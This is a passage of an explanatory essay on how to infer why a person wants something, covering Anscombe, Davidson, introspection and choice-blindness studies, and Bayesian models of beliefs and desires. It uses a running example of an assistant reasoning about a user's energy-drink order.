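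The person must also believe that each step leads to the next. Anscombe describes a man who says he is going upstairs to fetch his camera. If we tell him the camera is in the cellar, and he agrees but keeps climbing, we can no longer understand fetching the camera as his purpose. *The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) uses the same requirement to explain where the series breaks off. The man at the pump hopes that killing the occupants, who run the government, will lead to a perfect society. But he has no working idea of how it would, so he only hopes the action will bring about a perfect society, and "bringing about a perfect society" is not a further description of what he is doing.

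Knowing someone's end helps when their means fail, because it suggests other means. If the pipe has a hole, the man could plug it, carry the water up in a bucket or, as Millgram suggests, poison the milk bottles on the porch. Dana's series might run as follows.

| What Dana is doing it for | What else would serve |
|---|---|
| To have a crate of energy drinks | A crate from another shop |
| To have caffeine tonight | Coffee, or a single can |
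| To stay awake | A walk, or a short nap |
| To finish the report | Help with the drafting |
| To keep a client happy | A message asking for one more day |

Each step up the series adds substitutes that look less like what she asked for. How far up the assistant has to go depends on which substitutes it can get for her tonight.

### Where the series stops

Anscombe held that a series of "Why do you want that?" questions has to end in an answer that shows what seems good about the thing wanted. She suggests that anyone who thinks people can want just anything should go up to someone and say, "I want a saucer of mud." The other person will probably ask what for. Suppose the speaker has no purpose for the mud and just wants it. A listener who took this seriously would try to find out what seemed good to him about it. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or he finds it delightful, or he would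 like to have something to call his own. If he rejects every such suggestion and insists that he merely happens to want it, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense. We would understand him if he said that he loved the smell of mud.

A desirability characterisation describes what the person who wants a thing sees as good about it. Once someone has given one, Anscombe argues, it makes no sense to keep asking what they want the thing for. For example, a farmer going to market to buy a Jersey cow can explain that a farm like his could do with one, and it would be absurd to then ask what he wants something his farm could do with for. She allows many forms of good, including pleasure and health, but a person doesn't have to want a thing because it is good in one of these ways. Someone who finds lobster tasty but knows it is indigestible can decide either way.

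In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling raises two difficulties for this account. In one example, a man who lives for pleasure becomes convinced that only healthy food tastes good. He asks for a nut cutlet and, when asked why, says that it is healthy. If that were his final answer, we would take him for a hypochondriac. But he has a good answer to "What do you want healthy food for?", which is that he will enjoy it. So "healthy" at most makes his choice intelligible, and may not fully explain it.

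Gosling's other example is a man on holiday looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If we ask what is good about breakfast, he may agree that it is enjoyable and that it keeps him going until lunch. Both are true, but he hadn't thought of either, so neither is the description under which he wanted it. Breakfast is just what he has in the morning. He has reasoned from an end to a means, but his reasoning does not start from a desirability characterisation. If we counted "breakfast" as one, it would be hard to exclude lunch and tea.

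Millgram's reading of Anscombe suggests an answer to the nut cutlet example. He warns against listing the descriptions that can serve as desirability characterisations, which he compares to listing the possible premises of valid arguments. Whether "healthy" ends the series depends on the part it plays in a particular person's thinking, so it can end the hypochondriac's series but come midway through the pleasure-seeker's. Gosling anticipates a defence like this and points out that it leaves us unable to recognise the end of a series from the words alone. An assistant has to accept that limitation. When Dana says she wants the drinks "for energy", she may want to feel lively, or she may have six more hours of work to do.

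The breakfast example is harder to answer. Anscombe's defenders could call it a degenerate case of reasoning, which Gosling finds plausible up to a point, but they would still have to say what is wrong with it. Much everyday shopping resembles the breakfast example. If Dana says that she always gets a crate at the end of the month, she may truthfully answer yes to "Is it because you like the taste?" even though liking the taste had nothing to do with the order.

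Gosling also points out that "What do you want that for?" can express different interests. When we ask a chess player why he moved his knight, we may want to know his purpose, which was to threaten the queen. A teacher may want to know whether he has thought about strategy. Or we may have noticed that he loves moving the knight and want to know what attracts him, which is that he imagines knights in armour leaping over castles. Gosling concedes that an answer such as "It's fun" does end the series when we are asking about attraction.

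Even then, we can ask for a more specific description of what the person wants. In Millgram's example, someone is queuing for a roller coaster because it is fun. It would be obtuse to ask what they want fun for, but we can ask what is fun about it, and then what kind of thrill it gives them. For an assistant, these questions are often more useful than asking about a further purpose. If Dana says she just likes energy drinks, the assistant could ask what she likes about them. She might say she wants something cold and fizzy, and the assistant could then find a substitute without knowing why she wants that.

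### Putting the question to Dana

These arguments suggest a procedure for the assistant:

1. Describe the request in terms that Dana would accept, and find out whether she has a reason for it. If she didn't know what she was ordering, correct the order. If she has no particular reason, don't invent one.
2. If she names a further aim, check that she believes the order will serve it, and ask what the aim is for if a higher one might matter.
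3. Stop when no likely answer would change what the assistant does. This will often be well short of a desirability characterisation.

The assistant can do much of this without asking Dana, by guessing her answers, as long as it treats them as guesses she can correct. At 11 p.m. she will not want to answer five questions in a row.

Suppose she says the drinks are for a report due in the morning, and the crate can't arrive before Thursday. The assistant tells her so, which is like telling the man on the stairs that his camera is in the cellar. If she replies, "Then forget it," the report was her reason for ordering, and the assistant can look for caffeine that will reach her tonight. If she replies, "Get it anyway," the report may explain why she wants caffeine, but not why she wants the crate. The assistant might ask once more. If she says, "It's my turn to bring them on Friday," the assistant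 has learned a new purpose and a new date. If she says, "I always get one," it has reason to stop asking, and perhaps to check how many cans she has left.

The procedure picks out psychological explanations because they are the only ones that Dana herself must be able to give. The report can't be her reason unless she has it in mind, whereas caffeine withdrawal could explain her request even if she had never heard of it. The same is true of a habit or a shop that stocks no coffee. But some psychological explanations also fail the test. If Dana wants to look like one of the team but wouldn't admit it even to herself, she won't mention it when the assistant asks.

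The other three levels are harder to tell apart this way. Dana might say "No particular reason" if she were in withdrawal, copying her colleagues without noticing, or tapping yes out of habit. A good reason doesn't rule these explanations out either. If she says "It's my turn to bring them," she gives her reason and also mentions a norm, so a psychological and a social explanation are both available. Similarly, if she says "I get a headache without one," she gives her reason and also mentions a bodily state.

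Dana may also sincerely say "the report" on a night when she would have ordered the crate anyway. On Singh's reading, Anscombe has to say that the report is still her reason, because only her own understanding of what she is doing counts. Speaks regards self-deception as a counterexample that Anscombe can't avoid, and most philosophers now agree with Donald Davidson that a reason explains an action only if it also helped to cause it.

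## Whether the reason given is what produced the desire

Davidson argued that reasons can be causes in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), when the prevailing view was that they could not. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers then thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, trace his interest in the question partly to a doctoral student who had spent a year in England with Anscombe. They report that his argument quickly became the new orthodoxy. For Dana's assistant, the issue is whether the reason she gives, "I have a report to finish", is what made her want the drinks or only how she makes sense of wanting them.

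### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson held that acting for a reason involves a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind, a pair he called the primary reason. Dana might favour anything that will keep her awake tonight and believe that ordering energy drinks will do so. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explains the idea with Davidson's example of a man who flips a switch, which lights up a room and alerts a burglar. The man lit the room intentionally, because he wanted to light it and knew that the switch would do so. He did not alert the burglar intentionally, because he had no such want or belief about doing that.

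A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of someone with two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person may recognise both reasons but act on only one. Either would make the hoovering sensible, so showing that it was sensible doesn't identify the reason they acted on. Davidson argues that the person acted *because* of one of the reasons, and that we can explain this "because" only by saying that the reason caused the action. Speaks notes that Davidson's main argument for this is that there is no real alternative.

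Dana's report could likewise make her order sensible on a night when she ordered only because the shop's reminder appeared.

### The objection from logic

The main objection to treating reasons as causes in the 1950s and early 1960s was that reasons are connected to actions by meaning, whereas a cause and its effect must be separate. In one version, giving a reason just redescribes the action. "She's ordering a crate" becomes "she's preparing for a long night", and since there is only one event, the reason can't have caused the action. Davidson replied that we often describe one event by mentioning another. We can call a patient's pain "what the dentist's drilling caused", but the pain and the drilling are still two events.

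Another version holds that statements about reasons are true by definition, while we learn causal truths from experience. Davidson doubted that statements about reasons are true by definition. He also argued that the way we describe two events can make a causal statement true by definition without changing whether one event caused the other. For example, "Whatever made Dana order the crate made her order it" is true by definition, but something still made her order it.

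A third objection is that people usually know their reasons without consulting evidence, and it is hard to see how they could know a causal relation that way. Davidson conceded that people are occasionally wrong about their reasons, and replied that we can sometimes be convinced of a causal relation without gathering evidence for it. Speaks says this doesn't explain how such knowledge is possible. Of the three objections, this one matters most to an assistant, because if reasons are causes, Dana could be sincerely mistaken about hers.

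### Deviant causal chains

Davidson later described a case that shows why causation by a suitable want and belief isn't enough. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the movement they would justify, but he never chose to let go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

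The usual repair is to require that the want and belief cause the action "in the right way". Speaks describes a modest and a more ambitious version. The modest one compares action with seeing. Seeing a tree requires that the tree cause the experience in the right way, and philosophers can leave scientists to work out what that way is. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. The ambitious version requires the person's want and belief to keep guiding a simple bodily movement while it happens, and the further results to come about according to the person's plan. The climber's loosening grip fails this test because nothing was guiding it.

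Deviant chains can affect shopping too. Suppose Dana is so anxious about her deadline that her hand slips and she places an order by tapping "yes" on a reminder she meant to dismiss. The order depended on the deadline, since without it she would have dismissed the reminder, but she never decided to order anything. An assistant that looks only for what the order depended on will infer a desire she didn't have.

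### Explaining actions by their aims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) describes two ways of explaining actions without treating reasons as causes. One is to show how the person's reasons made the action intelligible to them. This has trouble identifying which reason the early hooverer acted on, because both made the action intelligible to them. The other, Anscombe's, is to appeal to the person's own understanding of why they acted. That would identify the reason, but it leaves little room for the person to be honestly mistaken about it.

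The other approach is teleological, which means it explains an action by its aim. When a spider crosses a table, we can explain its leg movements by its aim of reaching the other side, without attributing any reasoning to the spider. A defender of this approach can answer Davidson that the two possible hooverers have different aims. Someone who aims to annoy the neighbour will stop on learning that the neighbour is away, while someone who is short of time will carry on. The operative reason is then the one that specifies the aim, and we can identify it without saying that it caused anything.

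This is probably the best non-causal answer, but it leaves open why the behaviour adjusts to one aim and not the other. The obvious explanation is that the wish to annoy the neighbour is steering it, which sounds causal. The teleologist can insist that being directed at a goal is a basic fact that needs no explanation. Even so, the causal view explains sincere mistakes better. The disagreement matters less for an assistant, because both sides would find out why Dana wants the drinks by seeing what she does when circumstances change.

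### Reasons that favour, motivate or explain

Davidson's primary reason is a pair of mental states, and many philosophers who accept that reasons have something to do with causes now reject this part of his account. They point out that people deciding what to do rarely think about their own minds. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. He thinks about what she has done, not about what he believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his case to separate three kinds of reason:

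- A normative reason favours an action. Othello has none, since Desdemona is faithful.
- A motivating reason is one he acts on, in this case her supposed infidelity.
- An explanatory reason accounts for what he does. His believing that she was unfaithful explains the killing even though the belief is false.

Philosophers disagree about whether a false proposition, such as the one Othello believed, can be a motivating reason. Alvarez, a philosopher at King's College London, argues that all reasons for acting are facts, which implies that Othello only seemed to have one. An assistant doesn't need to settle this dispute, but it should distinguish what is true from what the person believes.

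Suppose Dana's manager has moved the deadline to Friday and Dana hasn't seen the message. Her motivating reason is that the report is due in the morning. Her belief that it is due then explains her request, but the actual deadline gives her no normative reason to stay up. If the assistant has seen the message, it should tell her before ordering anything. Caffeine withdrawal could also be an explanatory reason for her request, even if it didn't count in favour of the request and she hadn't considered it.

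### What lies behind a reason

Psychologists have studied how ordinary people use these distinctions. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) compares two sentences about a student. "Anne studied for the test all night because she wanted to do well" gives a reason and implies that she chose to study. "Anne was nervous about the test results because she wanted to do well" gives only a cause, since she didn't choose to be nervous.

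When people explain an action by giving a reason, they assume that the person who acted was aware of the reason and that it made the action sensible. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room, but that she didn't know he had. But people also explain intentional actions by what led to the reasons, which Malle and colleagues call the causal history of reasons. If Kim didn't vote, her reason may be that she trusted none of the candidates, and the causal history may be that her whole family is apolitical, even if she never thought about her family. According to Knobe and Malle's *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, causal histories can include emotions, bodily states, personality traits, culture, upbringing and what other people nearby are doing.

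Explanations at different levels can fit together. A social or biological fact often explains a desire by explaining why the person came to have a certain reason for it. The fact can also be the reason itself, if the person takes it into account.

| Fact about Dana | Behind her reason | As her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her team shares energy drinks | She has come to think of them as what one drinks when working late | She wants to have some to offer |
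| She is in caffeine withdrawal | She feels unable to concentrate, so she decides that she needs help with the report | She wants to avoid a headache |
| The reminder has appeared | It makes her think of energy drinks just as she is wondering how to stay awake | She takes it to mean that she is running low |

New information affects a desire differently depending on whether what caused the desire also gave the person a reason for it, so telling Dana how many cans she has left can reveal whether the reminder gave her a reason. The causes of a desire can also outlast the reasons they produce. Once Dana finishes the report, withdrawal may give her another reason to want caffeine, such as being able to enjoy her evening.

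The scheme fits mechanical explanations less well. Malle and colleagues list mindless habits among the causal histories of reasons, but a strong habit may move Dana's thumb without first giving her a reason, in which case the habit is not part of any reason's causal history.

In six new studies, Malle and colleagues found no sign of the pattern psychologists had long taught, in which people blame the situation for what they do themselves and personality for what others do. A meta-analysis of 173 studies also found an average difference close to zero. The six studies did support Malle and colleagues' own predictions, including that people explain their own actions by reasons more often than observers do. So when the assistant asks Dana why she wants the drinks, she will tend to give reasons even if the background matters more. These studies show how people explain actions, however, not whether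 their explanations are correct.

### Shoppers who didn't mention position

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the one on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied it when asked directly whether position might have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson found the same rightward tendency among 378 people who compared four different nightgowns. They discovered the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence the choices with smell.

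In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide."

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about causes by judging what would plausibly have had the effect, as an outsider might. In the most telling study they report, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Leaving out a description of a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same effect. Judging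 by plausibility gives the right answer only when the real cause is also a plausible one. A deadline is a very plausible reason for wanting caffeine, so Dana would probably cite it whether or not it had mattered. Social influences may be easier to miss. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, yet persistently denied that the others had affected them.

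Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but say this bias had little effect because they were no better than their participants at predicting what would matter. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the sceptical conclusions others have drawn from the stocking study. It argues that introspection should be judged by what people can report about the process of deciding, whereas the study asked about the causes of that process.

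A shopper might truthfully say that she chose a pair because it felt smoother, even if its position had made it seem smoother in some way nobody has established. In Malle's terms, position would then be part of the causal history of her reason. However, smoothness can't explain why she chose the right-hand pair rather than an identical one on the left, but position may.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

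The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but it can't show which shoppers were influenced. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individual cases. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%, and in no more than 26% even counting those who mentioned the switch afterwards. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness.

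Three raters who didn't know which trials involved a switch found no difference between switched and unswitched trials in how emotional, specific or certain the explanations were. Some people praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. These look like clear cases of confabulation, sincerely giving a reason that did not produce the choice. But other people were evidently still giving their original reason, because they described the face they had first picked. One said "she smiled" while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

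The result extends to products. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the contents before people sampled their "choice" again. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Other researchers have replicated the basic effect, but detection rates depend heavily on the task and on when people are asked. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that Singaporean participants in a computerised version noticed 16.9% of switches at once. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports a similar immediate rate of 18.9% for decisions about identifying a person, but participants detected 60.9% at some point. In *Self-Relevance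 Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of 87 adolescents objected at the time, and more than half said afterwards that they had noticed.

Some people may therefore notice the switch and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In two experiments with 64 people in total, a computer sometimes showed participants the picture they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. Their pupils widened on these trials whether or not they reported a switch. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the change but hesitate to mention it, perhaps because they think that they pressed the wrong key or that the switch is part of the experiment.

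This is strong evidence against assuming that people who don't mention a switch haven't noticed it, though a widened pupil doesn't prove that someone knows what has gone wrong. In the first experiment, only 11 people had usable data from switches that they neither mentioned nor identified later. If Grassi and colleagues are right, many of the explanations were insincere and made up out of politeness, so they weren't confabulations. An assistant still couldn't rely on them. If it sends Dana the wrong drink and she says she likes the flavour, she may just be avoiding an argument.

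### When people do know

People are much better at reporting how they weigh things they have consciously compared. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices, then compared these estimates with the reported weights.

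The correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all the same choices and were paid for accuracy. That counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know their own minds only in the way an outsider could.

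The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues showed the relevant attributes on the screen and then asked about them, while Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that nobody would count in a product's favour. So an assistant can reasonably trust Dana when she says that price matters more to her than flavour, but it should be more cautious when she says that the reminder had nothing to do with her order.

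### Testing a stated reason

If reasons are causes, a stated reason supports a prediction. Dana says the drinks are for her report, so other things being equal, she should stop wanting them if that reason lapses. The assistant can check this when her manager moves the deadline, provided Dana knows about it, since her behaviour, like Othello's, depends on what she believes.

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.7 that the report produced her request and 0.3 that the reminder did. If it was the report, there is a 10% chance that she will keep the order after learning of the extension. If it was the reminder, the chance is 80%. She keeps the order. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the report produced her request is now:

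(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.07 / 0.31, or about 0.23

If she had cancelled, it would have risen to about 0.91. The calculation assumes that only one of the two was responsible. If either would have been enough alone, Dana will keep the order even though the report helped produce it. The assistant would then have to compare other evenings, including some with a deadline and no reminder.

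The assistant could instead ask, "Would you still want these if the report were due on Friday?" This is quicker but gives weaker evidence. The students who hadn't read about the messy crib were also confident about its effect, and they were wrong. Asking for reasons may also change the preference. In the Singaporean study, people who explained a choice came to favour the face they believed they had chosen, even when they had actually rejected it. The shift lasted for minutes but not for days or weeks, so an assistant shouldn't assume that a liking Dana expresses just after defending an order will last.

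Dana's answer is still useful if reasons are not causes, or if the report did not cause this order. She has given a purpose that she accepts and is willing to have her order judged by. The assistant can point out that the crate will arrive too late for the report, and she will have to treat that as an objection by her own standard. She might cancel for that reason even if she originally ordered because of the reminder. Her cancelling would show that the report matters to her now, but not that it was why she originally wanted the drinks.

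## Computing beliefs and desires from what people choose

An assistant that can't rely on Dana's account of her reasons can also find psychological explanations through inverse planning, which means working backwards from her actions to the beliefs and desires that would make those actions likely.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, give the example of a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Observers think of such explanations easily, although they have seen very little. Baker and colleagues model the inference with Bayes' rule, treating each possible goal as a hypothesis:

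P(goal given actions and environment) ∝ P(actions given goal and environment) × P(goal given environment)

The last term is the prior, and the term before it is the likelihood. Multiplying them for each goal and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after seeing the actions. To calculate the likelihood, we need a planner, the assumed process that turns a person's reward function and beliefs into behaviour. The planner in this model finds the route to the goal with the highest total reward, then applies the Boltzmann choice rule to each step.

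In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving past a wall towards one of three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. When the wall had a gap but the dot went around the wall anyway, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached more directly through the gap. They were inferring this from an option the dot had not taken, as in the choice-set calculations for Dana. The model that best matched their ratings allowed the dot to change goals along the way.

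### Beliefs and desires together

That model assumes that the person knows their environment, but shoppers often don't. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum dropped this assumption in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). In their example, a hungry student leaves the office and sees a Korean food truck. A second parking spot, hidden behind a building, may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat Korean food. The best explanation is that the student likes Mexican food most and had hoped to find it, although no Mexican truck is in the scene.

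The calculation has four steps:

1. List the combinations of desires (how much the student values each truck) and initial beliefs (what is probably behind the building), and give each a prior probability.
2. For each combination, use the planner to work out how the student would probably behave, given that walking has a cost and that new sights change beliefs.
3. Calculate the likelihood of the path the student actually took under each combination.
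4. Multiply each likelihood by its prior and rescale to get the posterior.

Sixteen people judged the student's desires and beliefs in 54 scenarios of this kind. Their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. When Baker and colleagues made the model assume that the student knew where every truck was, the correlations fell to 0.67 and 0.11. A version in which the student had beliefs but never updated them also did worse than the full model, at 0.61 and 0.39. People seem to find desires easier to infer than beliefs, perhaps because a hand moving towards a glass shows what someone wants more directly than what they think is in it. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues later extended the approach to also infer what a person has perceived, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017).

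These correlations measure how closely the model's inferences match those of human observers. They can't show that either were right, because the student was a moving shape with no actual lunch preferences.

The same steps apply to Dana's order. Suppose she wants either caffeine tonight (prior 0.6) or drinks to keep in stock (0.4). She expects the crate to come either tonight (prior 0.3) or in a few days (0.7), and these probabilities are the same whichever she wants. She can order the crate, walk to a shop that sells single cans, or do nothing, and she orders the crate. If she wants caffeine tonight, the walk is worth 1 to her, and the crate is worth 2 if she expects it tonight and 0 if she doesn't. If she wants a stock of drinks, the crate is worth 2 and the walk 0. Doing nothing is always worth 0, and β in the Boltzmann rule is 1.

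| What she wants | When she expects the crate | Prior | Likelihood of ordering | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine tonight | Tonight | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Caffeine tonight | In a few days | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Drinks in stock | Tonight | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Drinks in stock | In a few days | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

The probability that she wants caffeine tonight has fallen from 60% to 40%, since a crate is an unusual way to get it. But if she does want it tonight, the probability that she expects fast delivery has risen from 30% to 57%. An assistant that wrongly assumed she knew delivery was slow would put the probability that she wants caffeine tonight at only 29%, because it would treat a possible misunderstanding about delivery as evidence about what she wants.

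### Allowing for temptation

The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Their own model allows for false beliefs and also for time inconsistency, which means making plans and later abandoning them. It uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d time steps away loses value according to the formula

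value now = full value / (1 + k × d)

where k sets how strongly the person discounts the future. Suppose k is 1, an energy drink is worth 6 to Dana when she drinks it, and a good night's sleep is worth 10 to her one step later. With the can in her hand, the drink is worth 6 and the sleep 10/2, or 5, so she drinks it. Three steps earlier, the drink was worth 6/4, or 1.5, and the sleep 10/5, or 2, so she would have chosen to sleep. Her tastes have not changed in the meantime, but she wants different things at different times of day.

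Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people who discount this way. A naive planner doesn't foresee the reversal. In their example, the naive planner sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model infers the person's type, discount rate, beliefs and tastes together from the route, which can produce rival explanations. Someone who takes the longer route may be avoiding the donut shop, or may want noodles from a shop on that route and not know it is closed.

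The researchers compared the model's inferences with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people had seen the diner's earlier trips to the café and knew that the diner was well informed. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the diner gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model could represent all but a few of their explanations.

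The third experiment tested whether people infer preferences by counting choices. Fifty people saw a diner eat donuts on two trips and go to the café on one, by the route that avoided temptation. 54% of them judged that the diner preferred the café, and the model gave that conclusion a probability of 59%. The margin of error on the human figure was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. But counting choices would favor donuts, and a version of the model without time inconsistency inferred that the diner preferred them.

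The standard is again agreement with human judges, and Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative as a priority. The model also assumes that the undiscounted values are the diner's real preferences and that the pull of the donut is a bias. Most people would probably accept this assumption about smoking. It is less obvious that Dana's wish for sleep, as she sees it at noon, should count for more than her wish for a drink at 11 p.m. when she has work to finish.

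### Storing what a want is for

These models explain behaviour by what a person values, but they usually give each outcome a number without recording why it has that number. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that this omission makes it needlessly hard to predict wants a person has never shown. Almost everyone would prefer not to have a scorpion in the bedroom, though few have ever faced that choice. We can predict this preference in a stranger because a scorpion threatens health, which we are confident the stranger values.

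De Font-Reaulx therefore splits the value of an outcome o into two parts:

V(o) = r(o) + [sum of Impact(o, x) over the other outcomes x that o affects]

Here r(o) is the outcome's intrinsic value, what it is worth to the person for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to what the person can expect with regard to x:

Impact(o, x) = [expected value of x or its absence if o happens] − [the same if o doesn't happen]

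The probabilities are the person's own, so the formula covers what people want given what they believe.

The paper's main example is a woman named Miriam who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she puts her risk of flu at 0.1 with the vaccine and 0.4 without it. Her expected value is 0.1 × (−10) = −1 with the vaccine and 0.4 × (−10) = −4 without it, so the vaccination's impact is −1 − (−4) = 3. If she sees nothing good or bad in the vaccination itself, its total value to her is also 3.

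A system that saw Miriam get vaccinated and recorded only that she finds vaccination rewarding would predict that she would still want it if she were immune. A system that used the formula would calculate an impact of zero, since her risk would be the same either way. It could also infer from her vaccination that she wants to avoid the flu, and then predict what else she might do to avoid it.

Suppose finishing the report is worth 10 to Dana, and she thinks her chance of finishing is 0.9 with energy drinks and 0.7 without. The drinks' impact is 9 − 7, or 2. If she likes the taste enough to add 0.5, the crate is worth 2.5 to her. When she learns that it won't arrive until Thursday, her chance of finishing is 0.7 whether she orders or not, and the crate's value drops to 0.5. An assistant that had stored only the total of 2.5 couldn't predict this drop, or that coffee would be worth at least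 2 to her if it kept her working equally well.

The formula gives numbers to the series of answers that Anscombe's question "Why?" brings out. Applying it is difficult because an observer has to infer the links between the answers as well as the values. If Miriam got vaccinated because her employer required it, the system would be wrong to expect her to avoid the flu in other ways. The formula also includes only outcomes in the person's own picture of the world. Caffeine withdrawal may make Dana value a drink more, even if she isn't drinking it to relieve the withdrawal.

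### When different features come to mind

The chain from means to ends is only one way to record why someone prefers something. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) start from the properties of the options a person chooses between. At any moment, the person attends to only some of these properties. Those that influence the person's preferences are called motivationally salient, and together they make up the person's motivational state. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) describe the same approach as a way to bring motivating reasons into the formal theory of choice.

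Their example is a choice of cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Someone who attends to both properties might rank a sweet and healthy cake first, then a healthy one that isn't sweet, then a sweet one that isn't healthy, and last a cake that is neither. When only sweetness is salient, the two sweet cakes tie for first place and the other two tie for last. When neither property is salient, the person is indifferent between all four. These are different preferences, but a single ranking of combinations of properties generates them all:

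sweet and healthy > healthy > sweet > neither

Dietrich and List call this ranking the weighing relation. In their theory, it stays the same while a person's preferences change with the properties that come to mind. They show that a fixed weighing relation exists if the possible motivational states are sufficiently connected and two conditions hold. First, the person is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. Second, a newly salient property doesn't change the person's preference between two options that both lack it.

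The theory explains how Dana can prefer energy drinks to coffee on some evenings and not care on others. Both drinks contain caffeine, but her team's custom is to drink energy drinks. When she works alone, caffeine may be the only salient property, so she has no preference. Before a team session, the custom also becomes salient, and she prefers energy drinks. An assistant that averaged over both kinds of evening would record a mild preference that she never has.

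The theory also leaves room for other levels of explanation. Dietrich and List propose that observable contexts, such as a social role, a life circumstance or the way someone frames a choice, determine which properties are salient. A social custom, a bad night's sleep or a reorder reminder could therefore belong to the causal history of Dana's reasons. This flexibility could make the theory compatible with any behaviour. Dietrich and List reply that adding hypotheses about salience makes it testable. For example, if no more than three properties can be salient at a time, a person's preferences can sort options into at most eight ranks.

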